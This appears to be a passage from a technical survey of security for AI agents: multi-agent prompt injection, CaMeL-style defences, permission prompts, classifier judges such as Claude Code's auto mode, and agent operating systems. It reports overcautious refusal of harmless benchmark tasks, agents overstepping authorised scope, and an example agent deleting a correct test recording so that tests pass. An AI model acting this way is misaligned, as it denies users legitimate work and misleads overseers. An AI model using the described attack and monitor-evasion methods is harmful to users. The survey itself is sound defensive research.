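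Peters-Gill and colleagues call this boundary laundering, because untrusted data becomes a trusted instruction when it passes from one agent to the next. They also prove that any tree of two or more agents, in which each agent calls the ones below it, is open to this attack if one agent has a tool that returns untrusted data. This is true even if each agent is secure alone. The proof assumes that a user can ask any agent to pass the result of one tool to another. If the agent with the untrusted data has another agent below it, some request will make it read the data and include it in an instruction to the lower agent. If it has an agent above it, the higher agent can receive the data and send it back down in a second instruction. In both cases, the untrusted data can change an agent's plan.

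Schroeder de Witt, Krawiecka and colleagues (2025) claim more broadly in *Open Challenges in Multi-Agent Security* that security in groups of agents is "non-compositional", meaning that agents that are safe individually can form an unsafe system. Protecting individual agents still helps, however. An attack that had to take over the database agent itself failed in all five trials.

The remedy, multi-CaMeL, splits each call between agents into two parts. A corrected call to the notification agent might look like this:

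```
notification_agent(
    message="Send the text in 'summary' to Julie on Slack.",
    variables={"summary": summary})
```

The receiving planner reads `message` but sees only the names of the variables. Its program can fetch their contents when it runs. The interpreter blocks any call whose `message` depends on a tool's output, and it keeps each variable's record of sources when the variable passes to another agent.

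### Attack rates and completed tasks

Peters-Gill and colleagues tested this on MultiAgentDojo, a version of AgentDojo that divides the tools among two to four sub-agents under an orchestrator. They did 949 runs under attack for each model and level of protection. All figures in the table are percentages.

| Model | Attacks, no protection | Attacks, CaMeL in each agent | Attacks, multi-CaMeL | Tasks, no protection | Tasks, CaMeL in each agent | Tasks, multi-CaMeL |
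|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5 | 1.5 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 91.1 | 84.4 | 84.4 |
| GPT-5.5 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 86.6 | 73.2 | 66.0 |
| GPT-4.1 | 36.1 | 0.5 | 0.0 | 78.4 | 38.1 | 24.7 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 24.6 | 0.4 | 0.0 | 76.3 | 42.3 | 26.8 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite | 2.1 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 27.8 | 13.4 | 7.2 |
| Average | 12.9 | 0.2 | 0.0 | | | |

The task figures for Fable 5 exclude the 52 of 97 harmless tasks that the model refused to do, perhaps because it recognised that the benchmark was about attacks.

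Two older models, GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, account for nearly all of the 12.9%. The drop from 0.2% to 0.0% is about nine runs out of 4,745, all of them cases of boundary laundering. Nine runs are weak evidence on their own, and the three-agent attack and the proof support multi-CaMeL more strongly.

The weaker models lost most of their usefulness with protection. GPT-4.1 completed 78.4% of tasks without multi-CaMeL and 24.7% with it. GPT-5.5 lost about 21 percentage points and Fable 5 about 7. On AssetOpsBench, a benchmark of industrial maintenance tasks, Fable 5 lost more than GPT-5.5, falling from 88.4% to 67.9% while GPT-5.5 fell from 87.5% to 79.5%. Stronger models tend to lose less, as Peters-Gill and colleagues conclude, but a loss of a fifth of all tasks is more than the "modest" loss they describe for the strongest ones.

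GPT-5.5 got no measured benefit in return, since no attack succeeded against it even without protection. A model like that may still need CaMeL, because the benchmark's attacks do not adapt to the model, and in a large competition people found successful attacks on every leading model tested. Multi-CaMeL's protection does not depend on the model recognising an attack.

### False content in a permitted field

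The MultiAgentDojo tests ran without any policy on data, so they measured only whether attackers could change the plan. Attackers can also falsify the data the plan uses without changing the plan itself. In Bob's case, a policy that allows only known recipients would block the wrong address, but no such rule would catch a summary that omits the one important email, because a summary can be any text.

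A false value can also decide which part of the plan runs. *CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too* (Foerster, Blanchard and colleagues, 2026) calls this branch steering. The paper adapts CaMeL and FIDES to agents that use a computer through its screen, mouse and keyboard. The planner never sees the screen, so its program must cover many possible situations in advance. Programs averaged 41 tool calls and 40 branches, compared with about five tool calls and four branches on AgentDojo. A quarantined vision model answers questions such as whether a cookie banner is visible, and the answers determine which branch runs.

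Foerster and colleagues placed a fake cookie banner inside an advertisement. The agent's plan included a routine step for dismissing cookie banners, so the agent was following its plan when it clicked on the advertisement and opened the attacker's site. CaMeL's data policies are hard to apply here because the coordinates of a click don't show whether it will close a window or delete a file. Cross-checks by other models did not reliably stop the attack either.

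This version of CaMeL kept at most 57% of the performance of leading models from 2025. It used 1.88 times as many tokens as an unprotected agent, while the FIDES version used 29.6 times as many because it queried the planner with the full history at every step.

*Securing Computer-Use Agents Against Branch Steering Attacks* (2026) presents COBRA, a form of network control that checks what a click causes instead of the click itself. Before the task begins, COBRA sets separate limits on the web requests and tool calls that each branch of the plan may make. The agent may still click the fake banner, but COBRA can refuse the resulting request for the attacker's page. It blocked 1,289 of 1,312 attack cases from four benchmarks.

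### Plans that depend on what the agent reads

Costa and colleagues call a task data-dependent if no single sequence of tool calls and final answer works for all possible data. By their count, such tasks make up 5% of AgentDojo's office tasks and 10% of its travel tasks, but about 43% of its Slack tasks and 44% of its banking tasks. Many of the banking tasks ask the agent to read a file and follow the instructions in it. FIDES then blocks the payment, as intended, because the instructions are labeled as coming from an untrusted source, even though the user wanted the payment made.

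A yes-or-no answer from the quarantined model solves some of these cases. If the user wants a meeting scheduled whenever an email contains a request for one, the planner needs only a yes or no. The quarantined model can then put the date and names into a variable that the planner never reads. This approach doesn't work if the email could contain any kind of request.

Peters-Gill and colleagues found that most of the lost tasks in their tests failed because the planner had committed to a program before seeing any data. In some other cases, a sub-agent could not find data for the requested dates or machine and returned data for similar ones. The parent's program then used the wrong data because it had no check for this.

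CaMeL probably hurts performance more on software repair than on office work. The program for `dates.py` works only if the file containing the bug is known in advance and the first repair succeeds. A planner could write a loop that tries again after a failed test, but a coding agent normally reads the failure message before deciding where to look next. That message may contain untrusted text, so CaMeL would hide it from the planner. Neither AgentDojo nor AssetOpsBench tests software repair, so their figures are a poor guide to how much performance a coding agent would lose.

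### Too many labels, or too few

A model's output may depend on any part of its prompt, so a cautious system gives the output the most restrictive labels found there. Over a long task, more and more values are labeled untrusted and secret, until the policy blocks harmless calls. Researchers call this label creep. *The Limits of Information-Flow Control Enforcement for Agentic Systems* (2026) examines whether an administrator can avoid it by changing the number of agents, how they connect and which tools each one has. Giving sensitive tools to separate agents reduced label creep, but no arrangement reliably prevented it.

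Finer labels are another option. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* suggests that a web agent could label each passage with the site it came from, but the model still mixes the passages when it writes. *Sightline* (2026) estimates which inputs influenced a tool call and drops the labels of the rest. In a test on AgentDojo with a small model, Qwen3-8B, it removed half of the unnecessary labels and missed a real influence in 3.9% of episodes, and no attack call got past an integrity policy. However, the labels then depend on an estimate, and attackers could look for cases that it gets wrong.

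Systems can also miss labels they should have applied. Garby, Gordon and Sands (2026), in *The LLMbda Calculus*, describe a leak in CaMeL's interpreter that goes back to a classic example in computer security. In its usual form, it looks like this:

```
rich = True
tmp = True
if balance > limit:
    tmp = False
if tmp:
    rich = False
if rich:
    send_email("outsider@example.com", "rich")
```

Suppose the balance is secret and above the limit. The program sets `tmp` to false, and the interpreter labels `tmp` secret because the change depended on a secret condition. The next condition is false, so the program skips the line that would change `rich`, and the interpreter never labels `rich` secret. Because `rich` still counts as public, the email goes out, and the outsider learns from its arrival that the balance is high.

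One run leaks one bit, but CaMeL retries a failed program from outside the interpreter, and whether the policy blocked an attempt can depend on a secret. Garby and colleagues point out that repeated attempts could reveal the whole secret one bit at a time. Multi-CaMeL has the same labelling flaw but does not retry. A planner that reads only trusted text is unlikely to write a program that leaks data this way, so the flaw is probably less urgent than a false address. It would matter more if the planning model itself were trying to leak data. FIDES deliberately does not track leaks through conditions, because doing so would rule out almost every publicly visible call after the agent had read a secret.

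Garby and colleagues wrote a small programming language for agents, LLMbda, in which every value carries a label and every operation passes labels on. They proved in Lean, a proof-checking language, that untrusted or secret inputs cannot influence results the labels protect from them, except by affecting whether a program finishes. The proof covers the interpreter that calls the model, so it applies to every agent written in the language. On AgentDojo's banking tasks, their agent with all its checks on did about as well as CaMeL with its policy checks off. Turning on CaMeL's policy checks halved its score. Attacks succeeded in two of 1,296 runs.

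An LLMbda program can treat an untrusted value as trusted only by explicitly lowering its label with the command `endorse`, so a reviewer can find every exception by searching for that command. Endorsing a secret value's integrity does not make the value public. In the developer's program, `endorse` would belong just before `deploy`, after someone or something has checked the new `dates.py`.

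## Who decides what an agent may do?

The mechanisms described so far all apply a policy that someone or something has to write. The broker in the deployment example signs updates to one program because a rule permits them, and it would sign deletions too if the rule permitted those. An agent's policy can come from four kinds of author, and many products combine several.

| Author | Time of decision | Basis | Typical mistake |
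|---|---|---|---|
| The user | At each action | The text of a prompt | Approving without reading |
| An administrator or developer | Before any task | Experience of other tasks | Rules that don't fit the task |
| A model that writes rules | At the start of a task | The request and trusted data | Rules that differ from what the user meant |
| A model that judges actions | At each action | The request and the actions so far | Treating a vague request as permission |

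### Asking the user

Anthropic found that users approved about 93% of Claude Code's permission prompts. By August 2026 the figure was 97%, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026). The company attributes these high approval rates to approval fatigue, in which people pay less attention to each prompt as they see more of them.

A careful user would also approve 97 prompts out of 100 if 97 of the commands were harmless, so a high approval rate does not prove fatigue. Anthropic commissioned an experiment that provides better evidence. A research vendor hired 1,053 testers for a coding study and, partway through each session, replaced the text of one prompt with a clearly dangerous command. Only 13.6% of the testers refused it. The refusal rate was about 17% when the command appeared early in a session and about 5% when it appeared after 50 or more prompts.

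Fatigue explains the decline, but most testers approved the command even early on. They were not working on their own code and had little to lose, which probably made them less careful. Prompts can also be hard to judge. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examines 290 reports of agents mishandling files. In 31 of them, the prompt showed a command but not its effect on the files. For example, `python3 setup.py` looks routine, but approving it lets the agent run whatever the script contains. In 80 of the reports, users had switched the prompts off.

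Many users approve agent actions in bulk. By June 2026, nearly half of Claude Code's active command-line users had written a standing rule that let some shell commands run without a prompt. Many of these rules covered a whole interpreter such as Python, which in effect permits any code. A quarter of interactive sessions started in bypass mode. *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), a study of software practitioners, warns that repeated approvals may reflect habit or deadlines rather than growing trust. A tool that learned its permissions from past approvals could therefore learn the wrong ones.

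Showing fewer prompts should help. Claude Code's sandbox cut the number of prompts by 84%. Users also seem to pay more attention to larger decisions, since they reject 39% of the plans that Claude presents but only 3% of permission requests. Some of the plan rejections probably concern the software's design rather than its safety.

### Settings that took effect before consent

A project's folder can contain settings for the agent, including hooks that run automatically. Because of the Claude Code flaws mentioned earlier, a developer who started Claude Code in a stranger's project to review it could run the stranger's hook without approving anything, so the stranger had in effect written part of the policy. NVD's *CVE-2025-59536 Detail*, an entry in the US government's vulnerability database, records one of these flaws, which Anthropic fixed in version 1.0.111. Claude Code now waits for the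 user to accept the trust prompt before running the project's hooks.

The user's answer then matters more, but the prompt may not explain what that answer permits. Help Net Security's *One keypress is all it takes to compromise four AI coding tools* compares the trust prompts of Claude Code, Gemini CLI, Cursor CLI and Copilot CLI. All four make trust the default answer. An earlier Claude Code prompt warned that the project could run code through tool servers, and it gave the user the option to trust the folder with those servers disabled. Anthropic later removed that option.

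### Rules written in advance

An administrator can write rules without time pressure, test them and apply them to everyone. Google Cloud's *Configure AI developer tools settings* describes controls that can block an agent's access to files outside its working folders or require approval for terminal commands. Developers cannot override rules that an administrator makes mandatory. A stranger's bug report cannot change them either, because they are set before the agent reads it.

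The right permissions depend on the task, but the task doesn't fully determine them. Zhou and Zhang (2026), in *Rethinking Access Control for AI Agents*, give the example of an assistant that has to turn records into a report, either by processing them locally or by sending them to an outside service. Both plans produce the report, but the second discloses the records to another company. Least privilege therefore depends on the plan, which an agent usually chooses after someone has set its permissions.

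### Rules derived from the task

A model can write a new policy for each request. Tsai and Bagdasarian (2025), in *Contextual Agent Security*, a paper for the HotOS workshop on operating systems, propose a framework called Conseca that works as follows:

1. The user makes a request.
2. A model receives the request, the tools' documentation and trusted context, meaning information that the developer believes an attacker cannot alter. It receives no email bodies or file contents.
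3. The model writes a policy that says which tool calls to allow and with what arguments, with a reason for each rule. The developer can have the user approve it.
4. The agent starts work and may now read untrusted data.
5. Ordinary code compares each proposed action with the policy. If the policy forbids the action, the agent receives the reason and can try something else.

Unlike CaMeL, Conseca lets the planning model read everything and keeps only the policy-writing model away from untrusted data. Text planted in that data can still mislead the agent, but it arrives too late to change the policy.

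In one example, Alice asks an agent to answer urgent work emails. The generated policy looks like this in simplified form:

```
send_email    allow   if the sender contains "alice"
                      and the recipient contains "@work.com"
                      and the subject contains "urgent"
delete_email  refuse
```

Tsai and Bagdasarian tested a prototype on 20 office tasks with invented files and emails, using Gemini 1.5 Pro, a 2024 model. They compared it with two fixed policies, a permissive one that allowed everything except deletion and a restrictive one that blocked every change. They also planted an email asking for messages about security flaws to be forwarded, and checked whether the agent could forward them when the task did not call for it.

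| Policy | Tasks completed, average of five trials | Blocked inappropriate forwarding |
|---|---|---|
| None | 14.0 of 20 | No |
| Fixed, permissive | 12.2 of 20 | No |
| Fixed, restrictive | 0.0 of 20 | Yes |
| Conseca | 12.0 of 20 | Yes |

Conseca was about as useful as the permissive policy and blocked an action that the latter allowed. The restrictive policy was easy to beat because every task required some change. The security result comes from a single planted email, so it shows that the idea can work but not how often it would fail.

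### When the generated policy is wrong

Ordinary code enforces a policy exactly, even when the policy is wrong. The rules for Alice's email are both too loose and too strict. The stated reason for the first rule is to limit replies to colleagues, but the rule as printed only checks that the address contains `@work.com`, so it would accept `eve@work.com.example.net`, which belongs to a different domain. The rules would also block a reply to an urgent message with the subject "Server down". Conseca relies on experts, or on automated checks, to notice when a rule doesn't match its stated reason.

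Such mistakes can be common. *Structured Decomposition for Reliable LLM-Generated Access Control Policies* (2026) tested a model that wrote policies in the Rego language in a single attempt. Of the policies meant to forbid something, 62.5% had the wrong meaning, and some contained no working prohibition at all. Of those that depended on who owned a resource, 60% left out that condition. A syntax check would not find these errors.

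Even a perfect model may not have enough information to set the right permissions. If the user asks the agent to carry out the tasks in a manager's email, those permissions depend on text that Conseca hides from the policy writer. When the request was to perform the tasks in urgent emails, Conseca allowed the planted forwarding request. Updating the policy after reading the email would help with honest tasks, but outside data would then influence the policy, as *Architecting Secure AI Agents* (2026) points out.

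The choice of trusted context can also be wrong. The prototype treats file names as trusted, but a stranger may have named a downloaded attachment. *Extending the Formalism and Theoretical Foundations of Cryptography to AI* adds that a hijacked planner could work out what the policy probably allows and combine permitted actions into a harmful sequence.

One remedy is to limit how much a wrong policy can permit. In *Trident* (2026), a fixed root policy limits what the agent may do, and a model selects rule templates within that limit. The model can narrow a template, for example by lowering the maximum payment to $2,500, but cannot write or widen one. Later additions need the user's confirmation and must stay within the root policy. In *ActGov* (2026), a model drafts policies, and a solver checks them against fixed security conditions before deployment. People still have to write the root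 policy and the security conditions, but these change less often than tasks do, so there is more time to get them right.

### A model as judge

Claude Code's auto mode replaces most approval prompts with a classifier, a model that judges each action before it runs. It became the default on several plans in August 2026. By November, interactive sessions on every plan started in auto mode, according to the *Claude Code Complete User Handbook* (2026). Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes how it handles an action:

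1. Tools that cannot change anything run without a check, as do actions that match a narrow rule the user has written. Auto mode suspends broad rules, such as one that permits any Python program.
2. Edits to files inside the project also run without a check, because the user can review them later through version control.
3. For other actions, the classifier gives a quick yes-or-no verdict, with instructions to block if in doubt.
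4. If that verdict is to block, the classifier considers the action again, this time with written reasoning.
5. If it still blocks the action, the agent receives the reason and looks for a safer way. After three blocks in a row, or 20 in a session, the user takes over.

The classifier receives the user's messages and the agent's tool calls, but not the agent's explanations or the tools' results. The agent therefore cannot argue for an action, and text in a bug report that the agent reads does not reach the classifier directly. However, the classifier often cannot determine what a command affects. If the agent cancels job `abc123`, for example, the classifier may be unable to tell whose job it is.

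In Anthropic's tests, auto mode caught roughly 83% of overeager actions, in which the agent exceeded the user's authorisation while trying to help. It blocked 0.4% of 10,000 ordinary tool calls. The tests included only 52 overeager actions, so the 95% Wilson interval for the miss rate is about 9% to 30%. In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the classifier identified the danger but classified the action as authorised by the user. For example, a user who says "clean up the PR" may not mean that the agent can overwrite the project's history.

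Auto mode also blocked 89% of the dangerous commands shown to the 1,053 testers. These commands were clearly dangerous, so they were easier to judge than an overeager action. Anthropic still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to production systems.

### Requests that leave the limits unstated

Independent tests with vague requests gave much worse results. For *Measuring the Permission Gate*, Ji, Li and colleagues (2026) wrote 128 requests that made the goal clear but not which objects the agent could change. Auto mode let through 81% of the actions that went too far, partly because 36.8% of all changes were edits to project files, which skip the classifier. Of the overreaching actions the classifier did judge, it missed 70.3%.

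In *Explicit Authorization Scope Improves LLM-Based Permission Checking in Coding Agents*, Yang, Zhou and colleagues (2026) used the same requests to find out why. In one case, the user asked the agent to delete old experiment files from a range of tickets. The agent proposed deleting another user's files too, and the checker approved. The benchmark permitted deleting only the user's own files, but the request didn't mention this limit. Of 143 actions that exceeded the agent's permissions, 132 broke only rules that appeared in neither the request nor the tools' output.

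Yang and colleagues then added one sentence to each request stating the permitted owner, environment and component, and had each product judge the same actions again.

| Product | Out-of-scope actions approved, original request | With the limits stated | Permitted actions blocked, original request | With the limits stated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code | 67% | 8% | 42% | 2% |
| Codex | 92% | 20–26% | 10% | 3% |
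| Qwen Code | 80% | 20% | 29% | 2% |

When the agents repeated the whole tasks with the limits stated, none proposed an out-of-scope action in 384 runs. Using a stronger judging model did not reliably help. Someone therefore still has to write the policy for a model judge, and much of the judge's error rate comes from having to guess it. However, the sentences stating the limits came from the benchmark's own answers, so they were always complete and correct, whereas a real user would leave things out.

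Stated limits do not prevent every error. In one run with them, Codex's checker rated 30 actions as poorly authorised but only medium risk, and approved 16 of them. Its stated reason was often that the action was small or reversible. A low authorisation rating should probably be enough to block an action or refer it to the user.

### Malfunctions and attacks

A judge can also break down. In October 2026, Li and colleagues tested the monitors in Claude Code and Codex CLI with five kinds of failure, including an empty reply and a dropped connection. In all ten combinations, the monitor blocked the action after one to three minutes of retries, which follows the principle of fail-safe defaults.

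With gpt-6.1-sol as the judge, Codex CLI's monitor approved 30 of 30 harmless actions and Claude Code's approved 14 of 15. Claude Code's monitor refused one action on a harmless test file, which it misclassified as irreversible destruction. A monitor that approved everything would have scored at least as well. Li and colleagues did not try to get either monitor to approve a harmful action, so their test does not measure how often an attack would succeed. They found that Codex CLI's monitor receives tool output and the agent's own justification, and that it stores its verdict in a file the agent can change.

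In a test commissioned by Anthropic, the company Trajectory Labs made 720 prompt injection attempts. None succeeded against three Claude models in auto mode. But the average success rate against Anthropic's latest models was only 0.09% even in bypass mode, so the test could show little about what auto mode adds. Crosley's *Claude Code Auto Mode Is Not a Security Boundary* cites a later demonstration in which attacks on auto mode succeeded in three or four out of five runs.

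Willison (2026) accepts in *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* that auto mode is better than constant prompts, but he wants more independent evidence. He describes a software package whose instructions tell the agent to use a second package to fetch model files before running the tests. The second package steals data, but the command looks like ordinary setup, so it is hard to see how a judge could recognise it as an attack.

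### A permission that the task needs

Suppose the developer's tests compare the output of `dates.py` with 40 recorded outputs in a folder. The repair makes 12 recordings out of date, because they contain the old, wrong dates. The developer asks the agent to delete the outdated recordings and get the tests passing, and the policy gains one line:

```
delete_file(path)   allow   if path is inside /home/dev/app/tests/recorded
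```

The agent deletes the 12 files. One test still fails, because the repair handles leap years incorrectly and the recording for that test, `leap.txt`, is right. The agent deletes `leap.txt` too. The test suite skips any comparison that has no recording, so all the tests pass and the bug remains.

The task required the right to delete files in that folder, and the agent did the damage using only that right. The rule checks only the tool and the folder, which are the same for all 13 deletions, so it cannot distinguish the thirteenth from the other 12. Any policy must give two calls the same answer if they agree in everything it checks. *Let the Agent Do It?* reports the same problem in practice, with participants describing agents that stayed within their permitted workspace but did more than the user intended.

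To write a narrower rule that lists the 12 outdated files, someone would have to work out which recordings are wrong, which is most of the task. Narrower permissions help more in the case that Yang and colleagues describe because software can look up who owns a file, whereas nothing similar marks `leap.txt` as the recording to keep.

The other policy authors would have trouble here too. A user who has just approved 12 deletions will probably approve another that looks the same. A model that writes the policy before the agent reads any files cannot determine which recordings are correct. Auto mode's classifier would receive a request to delete recordings and a command that deletes one, but not the test result that explains why the agent chose that recording. Giving the classifier that result might help, but would also expose it to any text an attacker can get into the test output.

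The harness can instead make deletion reversible by moving the files to a folder that the agent cannot reach. The developer then reviews all 13 at once, next to the test results, before the harness removes them for good.

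## Would an operating system designed for agents do better?

Most of the controls described so far run on top of a conventional operating system, in a harness, a proxy or a policy engine. The operating system still offers every program the same general operations, such as opening a file, starting a process or connecting to an address. *AgenticOS* (Zhao, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), which presents a design from the Chinese technology company Tencent, argues that these are the wrong operations to offer an agent.

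Their example is a user who asks an agent to summarise a project's experimental results. The user has authorised a task, but the agent's process often receives general powers to read files, use the network, start other programs and load new code. An attacker who takes over the agent can combine these powers to do something the user never asked for, such as sending the results to a stranger. In a system built around tasks, the agent would get one function for each thing the task needs, and no general powers to combine.

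In *Towards an Agent Operating System*, Steinder and Franke (2026) also argue that conventional systems assume a program acts only on its own memory or on resources the platform controls, whereas agents send emails, make payments and delete production records. They say no existing operating system separates reversible operations from irreversible ones or requires stronger authorisation for the latter.

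### AIOS and the sharing of models

The phrase "agent operating system" originally had little to do with limiting agents. *LLM as OS, Agents as Apps* (2023) compared a language model to a kernel, its context window to memory and agents to applications. Mei, Zhu and colleagues then built *AIOS* (2024), a system that shares models, memory, storage and tools among many agents. It treats each model as a processor core and uses a scheduler to decide which agent's request runs next.

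AIOS mainly addresses congestion. When many agents send prompts to one graphics processor, its memory fills up, some requests fail and the agents have to try again. AIOS queues the requests and can pause a long answer, save the text so far and resume later. In one test, up to 250 agents shared a small model that could handle only one prompt at a time. Total running time fell from 152 to 74 minutes.

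Its access control is basic. A table assigns each agent to a privilege group, which determines whose records the agent may read, and the user must confirm irreversible operations such as deletions. Mei and colleagues measured speed and task success, not resistance to attack. Ke's objection to agent frameworks also applies here, since agents in such systems are usually objects or threads inside a single process.

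### The four layers of AgenticOS

AgenticOS aims to limit agents, and it assumes that an attacker may already be running code inside one. It has four layers.

| Layer | Function | What the agent cannot do |
|---|---|---|
| Ghost Kernel | Separates agents' memory, allots processor time and records a hash of each environment's starting state | Make any direct request to this kernel |
| Logic Shutter | Checks each request against the task's declaration, labels data and keeps the log | Use a right outside the task that it belongs to |
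| Agent Capsule | Runs the agent's own code | Open files by path, start programs or open network connections |
| Semantic Boundary Gateway | Carries out approved actions in the outside world | Read credentials or send raw data |

The declaration is a file called a manifest, which must exist before the agent starts. In Zhao and colleagues' design, it specifies the agent's identity, its inputs and outputs, its network limits, the tools and models it may use, rules about where data may go, and the points at which a person must confirm. A program called Weaver then builds the capsule from the manifest. If the manifest declares no network access, the capsule contains no code for making a connection.

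Weaver also inspects the agent's code and does not build a capsule if the code refers to anything undeclared. Twelve standard Unix operations, including `open`, `read`, `write`, `socket`, `fork` and `execve`, can never appear in a capsule. The build must be reproducible so that an outside auditor can repeat it and compare the results.

### From manifest to checked call

Suppose the developer wants the agent to repair `dates.py` and deploy the program. The left column below shows what the manifest might declare, and the right column gives matching functions from the paper's list.

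| Manifest entry | Functions in the capsule |
|---|---|
| Read the project's source, labelled private | `ReadDeclaredDoc` |
| Fetch bug report 812 from `bugs.example.org`, as text, at most five times, labelled untrusted | `FetchDoc` |
| Change `dates.py` | `ApplyPatch` |
| Run the project's tests | `RunUnitTest` |
| Query one model, up to a fixed budget | `OpenModelSession`, `ModelInfer` |
| Upload `dates-app` once, to one address, after the developer approves | `BuildArtifact`, `RequestHumanApproval`, `UploadArtifact` |

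When the model wants to read the bug report, the call works as follows:

1. The harness, inside the capsule, calls `FetchDoc` with the report's address and an identifier that links the call to its manifest entry.
2. The Logic Shutter checks that the agent holds a valid token for this task. It compares the domain, path, method, type of data and remaining budget with the manifest, and logs the decision.
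3. The gateway makes the encrypted connection, adds any credentials and downloads the report.
4. The capsule receives the report as a structured document labelled untrusted.

The stranger's planted paragraph still reaches the model with the rest of the report. But the model cannot read the cloud key, because it has no function that opens an arbitrary path and the gateway keeps the key outside the capsule. The agent also cannot post anything to the stranger's address, because the only upload function sends to `dates-app`, and that upload waits for the developer.

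The Logic Shutter, as described, compares structured requests with a list, as the policies in earlier sections do. Despite the talk of intentions, it does not interpret the user's English, so it would not have distinguished `leap.txt` from the outdated recordings either. In the paper, the agent submits the manifest, but the security analysis assumes that manifests come from a trusted source, so somebody has to review each one before the agent starts.

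Zhao and colleagues call AgenticOS a "conceptual architecture" and report no implementation or measurements. They expect each call to have more overhead than an ordinary system call because it may pass through several layers, but they do not estimate how much more. The design also depends on working hardware isolation and on a kernel small enough to verify or audit thoroughly, but the Ghost Kernel does not exist yet.

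### Agent libOS

Zhang's Agent libOS, by contrast, is working software. A library operating system is a library that runs inside an ordinary program and supplies services such as processes and storage. Agent libOS runs in Python on a conventional operating system and by default keeps its records in an SQLite database.

Each agent is a process, though the host's kernel doesn't track it as one. It has an identity, a parent, a working directory, a memory of stored objects, a queue of messages, a table of tools and a set of capabilities. It can start a child and wait for it, and it can pause, resume and exit. It starts from an image that contains its first prompt and its tools. The runtime can save the agent's state as a checkpoint and turn the checkpoint into a new image.

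For a request *r* from process *p*, the rule is

allowed(*p*, *r*) = live(*p*) ∧ capability(*p*, *r*) ∧ ceiling(*p*, *r*) ∧ approval(*p*, *r*) ∧ budget(*p*, *r*) ∧ operation(*r*),

where ∧ means "and", so one failed condition is enough to block the request. The process must be running and hold a capability for the resource. The ceiling is a limit for the current task, normally set by whoever runs the system. An agent might have a lasting right to deploy programs, for example, while the ceiling for a repair excludes deployment. Approval comes from a fixed policy or a person, and it cannot make up for a missing capability. The last condition requires the request to go through one of the runtime's defined operations.

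Outgoing data must pass a separate check that compares its labels with what the recipient may receive. If the data is too sensitive for the recipient, a person can sometimes approve its release. The approval covers only that data and that recipient, and the agent can use it only once.

The runtime also handles crashes partway through an action. Before it sends the deployment request, it records what it is about to do. If it crashes after sending the request but before receiving a reply, it marks the outcome as unknown when it restarts. The program may already be running, so the runtime does not send the request again, whereas a harness that simply retried could deploy the program twice.

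### Agents that write their own tools

Agent libOS is meant for agents that change themselves by installing skills, writing tools or starting child processes. A new tool may add to the actions a process can request, but it does not increase the process's authority over resources that already exist.

Suppose the developer's agent writes a tool that compares the 40 recorded outputs with the dates that the repaired function produces. The tool is written in TypeScript, runs in Deno, a runtime for that language, and may not import other modules. It can reach files or the network only through a function called `libos.syscall`, which applies the same checks that apply to every other tool. The tool can read the recordings because the agent already has a capability for them. If the stranger's paragraph had persuaded the agent to add a line that reads the cloud key, that line would fail even if nobody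 recognised the tool as malicious.

Under the same rule, a child process gets no more authority than its parent, and a process copied from an old checkpoint does not regain rights that were revoked after the checkpoint was made.

The protection depends on Deno keeping the code confined, and Zhang does not claim to have proved that it does. Code that escaped would have the rights of the account running Agent libOS, as tool servers that run as local programs already do. Zhang recommends putting such components in containers, WebAssembly runtimes or microVMs when a deployment needs stronger isolation.

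### How Zhang tested it

Zhang ran 33 tasks that covered files, shell commands, child processes, self-written tools and other features. A script chose the actions, so the results show what the runtime permits rather than how a model behaves. The table compares the full system with three simpler ones and with versions that lacked one component.

| Version | Tasks that passed the safety check | Unauthorised actions among those carried out |
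|---|---|---|
| Agent libOS | 33 of 33 | 0 of 119 |
| Tools called directly | 13 of 33 | 20 of 29 |
| Tools behind a confirmation step | 13 of 33 | 20 of 64 |
| Tools filtered by category | 13 of 33 | 20 of 29 |
| Agent libOS without separate memories | 31 of 33 | 2 of 121 |
| Agent libOS without limits on children | 32 of 33 | 1 of 120 |
| Agent libOS without its approval step | 33 of 33 | 0 of 118 |

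The full system also blocked nothing that it should have allowed. The simpler systems are easy to beat because they lack most of what the tests examine, and none is a real sandbox. Removing one component at a time is more informative. It showed that separate memories and limits on children each prevented at least one unauthorised action. Removing the approval step let no unauthorised action through, so these tasks do not show what that step adds.

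In a smaller test, a real model maintained a code repository, handled a refund in a browser, reconciled conflicting documents and analysed data, doing each task three times. All 12 runs were safe and successful, but by the formula given earlier for runs that all agree, the true rate of safe, successful runs could be as low as 76%. The test used only one model configuration. Some of the material contained planted instructions, but nobody adapted attacks to the system over many attempts.

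Another test compared showing the model every tool at once with letting it load groups of tools as needed. Each approach produced 13 fully correct runs out of 15. Loading tools as needed cut the prompt text by about a third but required 6.6 model calls per run instead of 3.7. Zhang makes no claim about the runtime's speed.

### Red Hat's read-only system

A much more conservative prototype from the Linux company Red Hat, built by its engineer Sally Ann O'Malley, keeps ordinary Linux but changes how an administrator builds and updates it. A single file describes the whole operating system, including the kernel, the agent software and the user accounts. A build tool turns it into an image, and every machine that starts from the image gets the same system.

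Most of the filesystem is read-only while the machine runs. The agent, OpenClaw, runs in a container under an account without administrator rights and can write to one directory. A small gateway called service-gator stands between the agent and services such as GitHub, so the agent gets limited rights there instead of the user's personal access token. The image contains no secrets; the administrator adds them after the first start.

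To update a machine, the administrator publishes a new image, and the machine restarts into it. If the new version fails, the machine can return to the old one. Updating this way makes it much easier to find out what changed, and it prevents the software on a dozen machines from gradually becoming different. But updates don't change the agent's own directory, so a new image would replace an altered system program and keep a hostile instruction that the agent had saved in its notes.

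Red Hat describes the prototype as early-stage research, not a product, and gives no measurements. The closest test is the earlier NemoClaw one, in which the container did not separate the users, skills and memory inside it. Red Hat's version would probably have the same weakness, because its container surrounds the whole agent. Red Hat suggests adding NVIDIA's OpenShell for finer limits.

### Can the new interface stay narrow?

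A task-based interface protects the user only while its functions stay specific. Zhao and colleagues acknowledge that AgenticOS fails if the functions together become as general as system calls. Users will keep asking for more functions, and every addition creates new combinations. The ban on 12 Unix operations is supposed to set a permanent limit.

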